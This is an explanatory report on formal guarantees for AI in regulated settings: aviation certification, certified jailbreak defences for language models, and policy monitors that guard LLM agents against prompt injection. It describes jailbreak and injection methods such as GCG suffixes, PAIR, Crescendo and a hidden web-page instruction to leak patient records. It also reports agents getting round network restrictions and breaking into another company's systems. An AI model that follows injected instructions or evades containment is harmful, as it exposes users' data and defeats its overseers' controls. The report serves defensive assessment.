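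A proof would be most valuable for generalisation, because EASA's guidance asks applicants for a quantified bound on it. Most such bounds are statistical, but Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a Collins method that gives a mathematical guarantee.

In a simple version of such an argument, test points cover the whole domain in a fine grid. If neither the network's output nor the correct answer can change quickly between neighbouring points, a small error at every point implies a small error everywhere. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At a hundred steps per input, three inputs need a million points, five need ten billion, and an X-ray with 150,528 inputs needs far too many to test.

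### Rules and standards at the end of 2026

Aviation is in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft through EASA's own rules. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the part of the Act that includes Article 15. A second proposal, announced for 2026 in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

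EASA's guidance on AI is more developed than its rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present, and took comments until 12 August. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities the following month, EASA (2026) said it expects evidence that a system performs its function safely "within its declared operational domain", with robustness testing, configuration control and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. That paper does not mention formal methods, but Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them as one of several emerging methods that EASA is exploring as a possible means of compliance.

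The operational design domain is central to this scheme but hard to define. EASA distinguishes the whole system's domain from that of the machine-learning part. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises the framework for giving little guidance on how to derive one from the other. A proof needs exact limits for each input, so this gap affects formal methods more than it affects testing.

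In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA argues that "black box" systems are unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach a decision. A proof does not answer this objection, because it can establish that a network never gives a certain output in a certain region, yet leave the reason unexplained.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing ED-324, an industry standard that might do for neural networks what DO-178C did for software. Its number in the United States is ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft, which excludes levels A and B and covers only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and do not change afterwards. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The two bodies were aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development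 that month.

In Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft, the developer has to show the absence of unintended behaviour through generalisation, stability and robustness, and then show that the version on the aircraft preserves the trained model's properties. The working group has discussed formal methods in some detail, and EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) presents a video on their use in the standard. Information security is outside the scope of the first issue, so a stability proof would count as evidence about noise and sensor error, and an applicant worried about attackers would need to address them elsewhere.

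Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA finds the draft too concerned with the development process and not enough with the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of each model, including sensitivity, the change in output when the input changes. This may favour formal methods, because a certificate computed for the deployed network bounds its sensitivity.

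So far the FAA has proceeded case by case. It agreed with Collins on how to certify a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and recorded the agreement in an approved "issue paper", the document it uses for novel questions. The function is level D because the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. Collins's initial submission included test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain and its training data. Cofer explains that developers can treat software at this level as a black box, testing whether it meets its requirements without having to rule out unintended functions. The FAA's first agreed route for certifying a neural network therefore applies at a level that doesn't require a formal proof.

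In the 2023 slides, Cofer proposes allowing networks even at level A if they have only a few numerical inputs with known limits and the developer can justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, other mathematics or extremely dense data. Neither authority has adopted this. EASA's initial policy excludes levels A and B however simple the network is, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group has not agreed on guidance for those levels. A proof covering the whole domain of a five-input network would address much of the concern about unintended behaviour, so the exclusion looks stricter than necessary for such networks. But collisions in the ACAS Xu simulations are a good reason to be cautious about what "the whole domain" includes.

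### Which conditions other sectors can reproduce

Five conditions made proofs usable in these cases.

| Condition | Example from aviation | Can other sectors reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few inputs with known limits | Five numbers in ACAS Xu | Yes for sensor readings and application forms, no for images and free text |
| Written specification | Never "clear of conflict" with an aircraft dead ahead | Sometimes, where physics or policy settles the right answer |
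| Bounded operating domain | Limits on distance, angle and speed | Yes for equipment, only roughly for patients or customers |
| Fixed build | A frozen model on a known computer | Yes, at the price of slower updates |
| System-level safety argument with monitors | A backup planner that can take over | Yes, if a person or a simpler method can step in in time |

The first two matter most, because together they let a proof cover a region of use instead of a list of test cases. Medical imaging has neither, but a credit-scoring model with twelve numerical inputs could have both. Its provider might specify that an applicant's score must not rise when unpaid debts rise and nothing else changes, and a verifier could check this for every permitted combination of inputs. Such a proof would be far more informative than certified accuracy on past applicants, though it would not show that the scores are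 fair or that they predict repayment.

Keeping a build fixed mostly takes discipline. EASA wants a static model under configuration control, and any change to the computer that runs it requires an analysis of which evidence still holds. The X-ray supplier can do the same by recording a hash of the model's weights and the hospital's hardware. A provider that updates a cloud service every week would have to recompute its proofs every week.

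Monitors can compensate for some of what a proof does not cover. In a demonstration that Cofer describes, a neural network and a conventional backup planner both proposed ways to avoid another aircraft. A separate software monitor predicted where each plan would lead and chose between them, and the engineers tested it with a deliberately defective network. The monitor is easier to verify than the network because it only has to recognise dangerous plans. But EASA does not accept a lower assurance level for a network merely because it is part of a larger system, so the applicant has to show in the safety assessment what the monitor catches.

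For the X-ray classifier, a monitor could reject images from unfamiliar scanners or with unusual exposure and send them to a radiologist. This works because a radiologist is available and a delay of a few minutes rarely matters. Checking whether the network missed a fracture on an ordinary image is harder, because a monitor that could do so reliably would be a better classifier than the network.

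Other sectors could also adopt DO-333's rule that a proof replaces a named piece of evidence. Even without formal credit, the X-ray supplier could list the planned tests in its technical file and state which ones the certificates make unnecessary. For example, it could cross out a test that adds disturbances of l2 size up to 1.0 to the 700 certified images, provided the hospital runs the smoothed classifier.

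## Certificates for language models

Suppose the X-ray supplier adds a chat assistant that explains findings to patients. The assistant runs on a large language model, which its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway. Researchers have published several certificates against jailbreaks since 2023. If the assistant is part of a high-risk system, the supplier may want to cite one under paragraph 5 of Article 15. These certificates depend on stronger assumptions than image certificates do, and two papers from 2026 report figures that their own mathematics does not support.

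### Why text is harder than images

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nothing lies halfway between two tokens, so a certifier can't add a little Gaussian noise to a prompt as it would to an image. It has to delete, hide or replace whole tokens or characters. There are also far too many possible attacks to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt.

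There is no agreed way to measure how much two prompts differ in meaning. Most certificates count edits, but changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds one character and multiplies the dose by ten, while translating a request replaces every word and keeps the meaning. Any limit on edits therefore includes some prompts that deserve a different answer and leaves out most ways of rewording a request. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks into seven types. Some add or shuffle tokens, while others use role-play, persuasion, ciphers, less common languages or a series of messages. Most of the listed attacks rework the whole prompt and need only ordinary access to the model.

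The output is open-ended too. The X-ray classifier returns one of two labels, but a chat model can phrase a refusal or a harmful answer in countless ways. Researchers therefore add a judge, usually another program, that marks each response as harmful or acceptable, and the certificate applies to the judge's verdict. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) concede in *SmoothLLM* that this decision is often subjective, and they assume that a judge is available. In their experiments, the model sometimes responded to a garbled prompt by saying that the prompt contained unrelated words and symbols. Several common judges count this harmless reply as a successful jailbreak.

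### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, avoid the problem of open-ended outputs by certifying a filter in front of the model. The filter labels each incoming prompt as harmful or safe. An attacker starts with a harmful prompt that the filter recognizes and adds tokens until the filter mistakes it for a safe one. Erase-and-check reverses this by brute force:

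1. It runs the filter on the prompt as received.
2. It erases the last token and runs the filter again, then erases the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens.
3. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions as harmful.

If the attacker added at most d tokens to the end, one of the versions is the original harmful prompt. So if the filter flags the original, the altered prompt is also rejected. This proof holds regardless of how the attacker found the extra tokens.

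The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 prompts. A much smaller classifier, DistilBERT, which they trained for the task, flagged all 120 prompts they had kept for testing. Finding no misses in 120 prompts gives 95% confidence that the miss rate on similar prompts is below about 2.5%.

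A filter that rejected everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the assessor also needs the error rate on safe prompts. With up to 20 tokens erased, the two filters let through about 97% and 98% of safe prompts. This share tends to fall as the erasure limit rises, because each additional version of a prompt is another chance of a false alarm.

The number of shortened versions also depends on where the attacker may add tokens. A 40-token prompt has 20 shortened versions if the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end, 610 if the attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, and 4.6 million if the attacker can scatter up to six tokens through the prompt. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with up to six scattered tokens, even the fast filter took 28 seconds per prompt.

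One of the procedure's faster variants checks a random 30% of the shortened versions. It caught more than 90% of the attacks in the paper's test within 0.03 seconds, but the certificate for the full procedure does not cover it.

The certificate's main weakness is its assumption that the attacker can only add tokens. A reworded request counts as a new prompt, and the certificate covers it only if the filter detects that prompt on its own. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful prompt itself to future work.

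### SmoothLLM and the fragile-suffix assumption

Robey and colleagues designed SmoothLLM to protect the model itself from attacks such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). GCG uses a model's gradients to find a string of apparently random characters that, when appended to a harmful request, makes the model comply. Changing a tenth of the characters in these suffixes was often enough to bring the attack's success rate below 1%.

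SmoothLLM therefore makes N copies of each prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each copy. It runs the model on all of them, has a judge mark the responses, and returns one that agrees with the majority. If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

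With 10 copies and α = 0.8, this is about 0.994, counting ties in the defender's favour. Voting only helps if α is high enough. At α = 0.3, the result is 0.15, so a single copy would do better.

Gaussian smoothing measures the vote share on the actual image, but SmoothLLM's guarantee derives α from an assumption about the attack, called k-instability. A suffix is k-unstable if the attack always succeeds when fewer than k of the suffix's characters have changed and always fails otherwise. Robey and colleagues call k-instability a simplifying assumption.

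SmoothLLM's guarantee depends heavily on k, the number of suffix characters that must change for an attack to fail, and the supplier can't know k for future attacks. In the SmoothLLM paper, the average prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters, 16 in total, and k is 8, then the probability α that one altered copy stops the attack is 0.78, and ten copies stop it about 99% of the time. If k is 12, α falls to 0.09 and ten copies stop the attack about 0.1% of the time.

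SmoothLLM worked well in tests against the attacks it was designed for, reducing GCG's success rate from 98% on the model Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent English. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 fell by only about half. The random changes also make the model less useful. With 5% of characters changed in each of 20 copies of the prompt, Vicuna's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

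Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that k-instability rarely holds in practice. They measured GCG and PAIR on two models with 7 billion parameters each. As they changed more characters, the success rate declined gradually and levelled off above zero. Their revised assumption lets an attack succeed with probability up to ε after k or more changes to the suffix, which gives

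$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[\text{at least } k \text{ of the changes fall in the suffix}]$$

In the worked example, an organization wants to stop at least 95% of GCG-style attacks on Llama 2 and accepts ε = 0.05. Fitting the curve 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013 to the measured success rates gives k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 10% of characters changed, α is at least 0.93. With ten copies, the voting formula then gives over 99.99%, which exceeds the 95% target.

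This figure is too optimistic. ε is an average over many attack prompts, but the voting formula requires a probability for each individual prompt. Suppose 5% of the prompts survived every change and the other 95% survived none. The average would still be 5%, but voting would stop only about 95% of the attacks, however many copies the defence made. The curve also includes a constant of 0.013, so no number of changes can bring ε below 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that curves fitted to one attack and one model may not apply to others, and they assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

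Fluent jailbreaks often have no suffix to disrupt. For *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, many of them role-play or invented scenarios, and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. In one of their case studies, character changes like SmoothLLM's made the jailbreaks more successful. In another, the number of tokens that erase-and-check removed did not affect the success rate. They stress that when an attack does not fit the assumption, the guarantee no longer applies and the only protection left is the model's own training. Their attackers did not know which defence was in place, so an attacker who did know could do better.

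Researchers are still developing this family of defences. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a step that rectifies each disrupted prompt, intended to make the model refuse harmful requests without becoming less helpful. Its theoretical analysis is meant to apply to any smoothing defence of this kind.

### Token ablation and a misprinted theorem

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide tokens instead of changing characters. They assume an attacker who knows the model completely and can edit up to R tokens of the user's message, but not the surrounding text that the application supplies. The method keeps the surrounding text and a random selection of the user's tokens, and hides the rest from the model. It records whether the model would refuse or comply, repeats this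 100,000 times and takes the majority result. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to handle the missing tokens.

With 70% of tokens kept, GCG's reported success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The reported rates for TAP and AutoDAN, two attacks that produce more natural text, fell from 68.9% to 0.8% and from 72.1% to 1.5%, respectively. These tests cover only three attacks, so the claim to cover every attack depends on a theorem.

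The theorem uses the fact that an edited token can affect only the samples that include it. If the message has n tokens, the method keeps k of them and the attacker edits r, the chance that a sample contains no edited token is

$$\rho = \binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For 40 tokens with 10 kept and 2 edited, ρ is (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or 0.558. In the worst case, the attacker switches the votes of the other 44.2% of samples from "refuse" to "comply". For "refuse" to still win, it must start with a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ), or 0.885, which means more than 94.2% of the votes.

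The theorem as printed requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ. In this example that is −0.115, so any majority meets it. A refusal with 60% of the votes would count as certified, although the attacker could cut its share to 16%. The printed requirement is wrong, because the paper's proof gives 2(1 − ρ) and a later proposition uses this correct form. The error also appears in the algorithm, so a supplier that implemented the algorithm as printed could issue false certificates.

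Correcting the error removes most of the result. A lead cannot exceed 1, so ρ must be above one half. When the method keeps 70% of the tokens, a single edit lowers ρ to 0.3, which would require a lead of 1.4. The table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radius the correct condition allows, even if every vote is for refusal. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%.

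| Tokens kept | Reported median radius (edits) | Largest possible radius | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

None of the settings that keep the model useful can certify robustness to even one edit. With the setting that might certify robustness to six edits, the model is only slightly better than guessing.

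The misprinted inequality doesn't explain the reported radii either. With 70% of tokens kept and 100,000 unanimous votes, it allows at most 7 edits, but the paper reports a median of 8 in one table and averages of over 14 in another. An assessor should disregard all the certified figures, although the measured attack rates may still be right.

Cheng and colleagues also describe their certificate as deterministic, but it relies on random samples and a 99.9% confidence bound, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The proof compares two messages of the same length, so it covers replaced tokens but not added ones, such as the 20 or so that the GCG attack typically adds.

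### Certificates for whole conversations

The certificates above cover one message at a time, but an attack can span several. In an attack called Crescendo, the user starts with harmless questions and moves step by step towards the harmful request. If the model stays safe in each turn with probability at least p, whatever the attacker does and whatever came before, then it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. A per-turn bound of 0.95 gives about 0.60 over 10 turns and 0.36 over 20. To guarantee 0.90 over 20 turns, the per-turn bound would have to be about 0.995.

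In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on simple multiplication. They sort conversations into clusters and separately bound safety within and between clusters. They also define "safety persistence", β, as a lower bound on the probability that a turn stays safe and keeps most of its distance from unsafe territory. This gives a bound of βᵏ, which they say is better than pᵏ when β > p.

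But β, the worst-case probability that a turn stays safe and keeps its distance, can't be greater than p, the worst-case probability that a turn stays safe. For Llama 2, the paper gives β as 0.79 and p as 0.78, which is possible only because both are estimates. A third bound combines clusters with persistence. By its own formula, it can never exceed the bound from clusters alone, yet its reported value after five turns is 0.36, compared with 0.34 for clusters alone.

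The table shows results for six models from 2023 and 2024. The measured columns give the share of 100 escalating conversations in which the model stayed safe throughout.

| Model | Reported bound, 5 turns | pᵏ, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Reported bound, 10 turns | pᵏ, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 46% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.36 | 0.29 | 55% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 38% |
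| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40 | 0.33 | 62% | 0.18 | 0.11 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.44 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.42 | 74% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.44 | 78% | 0.32 | 0.20 | 62% |

Even at face value, the best result guarantees only a 32% chance of staying safe for ten turns. The values are defined by the most harmful message the attacker may send, but Liu and colleagues estimate safety from 100 random samples per cluster, so the values aren't true worst-case bounds. Like RoMA's estimates for images, they measure safety under random changes rather than attacks.

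Liu and colleagues state that the formal guarantee covers only small edits to a reference message, up to five characters in their main experiments. It doesn't cover Crescendo, which works by persuasion over several turns. They note that measured safety stayed above the bounds in their escalating conversations, and suggest that the method may capture something more general. But those conversations followed fixed templates, which they describe as a weaker attack than the original Crescendo. They also cite near-perfect success for the original in fewer than ten turns. If that held for GPT-4o, its measured safety would be close to zero, far below 0.32.

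The default judge is a list of keywords. It marks any response containing a phrase such as "I cannot" as safe, so a response that began with a refusal and then gave the instructions anyway would pass.

### What each result supports in a compliance file

The table gives the strongest sentence that a supplier could defend for each method, assuming it reproduced the published results on its own system.

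| Method | Defensible sentence |
|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | The filter flags 92% of the 520 listed harmful prompts, and adding up to 20 tokens to the end of any of these does not get it past the full procedure. |
| SmoothLLM | If an attack always fails once eight characters of its suffix change, the defence stops it about 99% of the time, for prompts and suffixes of the stated lengths. |
| SmoothLLM, revised assumption | If each attack succeeds at most 5% of the time after six or more changes to its suffix, ten copies stop it more than 99% of the time, for the stated lengths. |
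| Token ablation | In tests, three named attacks succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. |
| Multi-turn certification | In 100 scripted conversations of ten turns, the model stayed safe in 62, according to a keyword judge. |

Only the first sentence contains an unconditional proof. The guarantee in the two sentences about SmoothLLM depends on a property of the attack, which the attacker chooses. The last two sentences report test results, which do not certify robustness.

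None of these certificates supports the claim that a model is safe from jailbreaks. That claim covers every prompt in every language, over any number of turns, so one working jailbreak refutes it. A certificate covers only a list of permitted changes to a starting prompt, and an attacker can write a new prompt instead. The claim also requires a definition of harm that covers every possible answer, but each method relies on what its filter or judge detects. Even without an attack, the Llama 2 filter misses 8% of the listed harmful prompts.

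### The case for certified components

These methods are most useful when applied to a component with a fixed set of labels. The best example is erase-and-check, which outputs either "harmful" or "safe", so nobody has to judge free text. Its threat model also matches a real class of attacks. Cheng and colleagues list it as a heuristic and give it no certified accuracy, although its guarantee is sounder than theirs.

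The X-ray supplier could use the same idea for a narrower task than detecting all harmful prompts. Suppose a small classifier checks each patient's message for signs of an emergency, such as chest pain, before the language model sees it. With erase-and-check around this classifier, any message the classifier flags will still be flagged if the patient pastes up to 20 tokens of unrelated text at the end. This helps with accidents as well as attacks, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a nurse's time.

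The technical file would need to specify the exact classifier, the erasure limit, and where in the message the extra text may appear. It should also report the share of emergencies flagged and the share of ordinary messages flagged by mistake, both measured on messages from the supplier's own patients. AdvBench consists of requests for things like malware, so results on it would give little evidence of how well the classifier flags messages about chest pain.

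SmoothLLM can still be worth running as a tested safeguard. GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, while SmoothLLM uses at most about 20 to defend against it. But the supplier should choose the model first, because Pratap and colleagues found that, within one type of attack, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence.

A supplier can also use the multiplication rule to limit the number of turns in a conversation. At 0.95 per turn, it can allow only two turns if it wants to guarantee 90% safety. A limit per conversation isn't enough, though, because an attacker may be able to keep trying in new conversations. The supplier would also have to limit attempts per user and reduce the harm from a successful jailbreak, for instance by giving the assistant no access to other patients' records.

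## Proofs about agents: what the surrounding software can guarantee

The X-ray supplier's chat assistant becomes an agent once it can use tools, for example to read patients' records, open web pages and send e-mail. A patient sees an answer as soon as the model writes it, but an action first passes through ordinary software, which can refuse to carry it out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce security rules outside it. The supplier then has to prove properties of the program that checks each action, not of the model's billions of weights.

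The main threat is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it should treat only as data. A web page that lists physiotherapists could contain hidden text telling the assistant to e-mail the patient's record to a stranger. Jailbreak certificates are meant to show that a model or filter resists such text. A check outside the model works the same way whether or not the model follows the injected instructions.

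### One rule, from policy to proof

Take the rule that patient data never reaches an outside address. The supplier could write it in Datalog, a small logic language that comes from database research. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog in FORGE, a program that checks an agent's actions before they run. In that style, the rule takes three lines:

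```
Deny(a)        :- SendsOutside(a), PatientData(a).
PatientData(e) :- FromRecord(e).
PatientData(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), PatientData(d).
```

The part before each ":-" holds if everything after it holds. The first line blocks an action that sends something outside and carries patient data. The second line labels whatever the record tool returns, and the third passes the label on to every event that depends on a labelled one. An attack would then go as follows:

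1. The patient asks the assistant to find a physiotherapist.
2. The assistant reads the patient's record, and the monitor labels the result as patient data.
3. The assistant opens a web page that contains the hidden instruction.
4. The model writes an e-mail to the stranger. Anything a model writes may depend on everything in its context, so the e-mail gets the label too.
5. The monitor derives "Deny", and the e-mail never leaves.

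The label follows the origin of the text and not its wording, so the model cannot remove it by paraphrasing or translating the record.

To prove this, suppose a permitted sequence of actions sent patient data to an outside address. A chain of dependencies must lead from a patient record to the action that sent the data. The second line labels the start of the chain, and the third labels each later event, including the action itself. The first line then denies that action, so the monitor would have blocked it, which contradicts the assumption that it was permitted. This argument holds for any model and any number of steps, so unlike the multi-turn jailbreak bounds, the guarantee does not weaken with each turn.

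Palumbo and colleagues state two assumptions behind such guarantees. Complete mediation means the monitor checks every relevant action before it takes effect. Faithful observation means the facts the monitor receives, including the labels and dependencies, are true.

Complete mediation is hard to achieve because software can send data in ways that are easy to overlook. Opening a web page, for example, can send out a patient's name if the page's address contains it. If the supplier's definition of "SendsOutside" covers only e-mail, the theorem is still true but the data can leak. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case in which the coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many network commands but not before "ping". A hidden instruction could therefore make it put secrets into the internet address that "ping" looked up.

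The agent may also find the gap itself. The same paper describes how OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with some safeguards off, used a shared software-download service to get around network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The paper argues that the incident shows mediation was incomplete, not that containment is hopeless. That is fair, but an assessor should still ask the supplier to have a strong model try to get past the monitor.

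Faithful observation depends on routine administrative work. These three lines do not label a diagnosis that a patient types into the chat, because it did not come from a record. A doctor who has left the hospital still counts as "inside" until someone updates the address list.

The proof doesn't establish whether a permitted action is wise. The assistant can still send one patient's results to another patient's doctor within the hospital, or tell someone with a fracture to keep running. The rule also blocks harmless actions. Once the assistant has read the record, it can't e-mail a physiotherapist to ask about opening hours, because that e-mail also depends on the record. The supplier could avoid this by generating such e-mails in a separate conversation that never includes the record.

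### FORGE

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial, provided both assumptions hold. The guarantee follows from FORGE's design and from the fact that Datalog always reaches a single verdict in finite time. It rests on an argument about the design, not a machine-checked proof of the code.

In one test, an agent had to summarize a document that contained hidden instructions. The agent leaked top-secret data in all five trials with only a warning in its prompt, and in none of five trials with FORGE. Five trials without a leak are, on their own, compatible with a leak rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence, so the evidence for FORGE depends mainly on the argument about its design.

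Results on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, show more clearly how much FORGE limits the agent's ability to complete tasks. The agent already had a simple defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. The 0.9% includes some attempts that FORGE had blocked. Without those, the rate was 0.2%, and the remaining attacks worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this setup.

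Blocking some actions can also help an agent succeed. In simulated airline customer service, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with FORGE, which returns the reason for blocking an action so that the agent can try again. One of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse with FORGE.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a similar test with a much worse outcome. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They kept trying other unsafe routes, such as inventing customer identifiers. This test used two fairly small open models, while the airline test used frontier models, which may explain much of the difference. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody has replicated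 it. How much a monitor reduces task completion evidently depends on how well the agent recovers from a refusal, so the supplier has to measure that reduction on its own assistant.

### ActGov

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks the policy itself for gaps before deployment. It describes each proposed action as a record with a fixed set of fields, each with only a few possible values. For the e-mail rule, the fields might be the destination (inside or outside), the source of the content (user, web or patient record) and the user's approval (yes or no), which gives 12 combinations.

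A language model drafts the rules. The SMT solver Z3 then searches for a record r and a verdict v that the policy allows but a safety assertion forbids:

$$\exists r, v:\ \mathrm{Domain}(r) \wedge \mathrm{Policy}(r, v) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{Safe}(r, v)$$

If a draft rule allowed any e-mail the user had approved, Z3 would return the counterexample "outside, patient record, approved". The developers would then have to change the rule or decide that patients may send their own data. Once the solver finds no more counterexamples, the policy satisfies the assertion for every possible record.

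The proof covers the combinations of values in the record, but not how they get there. While the agent runs, a language model fills in the fields that require reading, such as where a piece of text came from. If the model enters "web" for a sentence copied from a patient's chart, the verified policy may let the sentence out. Faithful observation therefore depends partly on a language model, though its task is much narrower than the agent's.

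Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must follow some third-party instructions to do their job. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded against each of the four models. When there was no attack, ActGov reduced the share of tasks that DeepSeek-v4-pro completed from 76.7% to 60.0%, but it didn't reduce the share for Qwen3.6-flash. When DeepSeek-v4-pro ran under policies developed for AgentDojo instead, no attack succeeded, but it completed only 10.0% of tasks. A hospital that reused a bank's policies would probably make its agent useless.

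### The LLMbda calculus

A rule about labels can miss information that leaks through what a program does not do. Consider a program that the assistant writes for itself:

1. Set A and B to "yes".
2. If the record shows a fracture, set A to "no".
3. If A is "yes", set B to "no".
4. If B is "yes", send an empty e-mail to an outside address.

For a patient with a fracture, step 2 changes A and labels it as patient data. Step 3 then does nothing, so B stays "yes" and unlabelled, and the e-mail goes out. For a patient without a fracture, step 3 sets B to "no" and no e-mail goes out. The outsider learns the diagnosis although no labelled value reached the e-mail tool. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a leak of this kind in CaMeL, a leading defence against prompt injection.

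Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that all its programs satisfy a form of noninterference. Run a program on two inputs that differ only in secret data, and the distributions of its public outputs must be compatible, meaning that they could differ only because some runs never finish. If the runs fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂, the statistical distance between the two distributions is at most

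$$\frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}$$

With d₁ = 2% and d₂ = 4%, for example, the distance is at most 0.03. For programs that always finish, it is zero.

The proof uses an imaginary run of each program that skips every part of the calculation as soon as it depends on a secret. The imaginary run therefore has the same public results for both inputs. Each public result is at least as likely in the imaginary run as in either real run, so the two real distributions must be compatible.

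The theorems are about the same interpreter that calls the language model, so the certified interpreter is the deployed one. The proofs assume that the code contacting the model over the network is correct. The tests used tools simulated in LLMbda, not connections to a real bank.

Some tasks require an exception to the labels. For example, a user who asks the agent to pay a bill wants it to act on a file that someone else wrote. LLMbda therefore has an "endorse" command that relabels untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues proved separately that endorsing data cannot cause secrets to leak, so the hospital's rule about patient data would still hold.

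They tested an agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had rewritten the file. A label records where a bill came from but not whether it is genuine. The total also overstates how effective the labels are, because only 423 of the runs really tested the enforcement. The other 873 used attacks that needed an action the agent's plan would never contain.

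With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 task runs when nobody attacked it. CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks off and 18 with them on.

| System and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| ActGov, AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| ActGov, AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
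| LLMbda, AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 0.5% | 75.0% |

Each arrow shows how an agent's results changed when the named system was added. In the FORGE row, both figures include the defence that repeats the user's request. With no defence, 25.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 79.0% of tasks. Garby and colleagues did not test an unprotected version of their agent. The tasks and models differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the systems.

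### Translating written rules into formal policy

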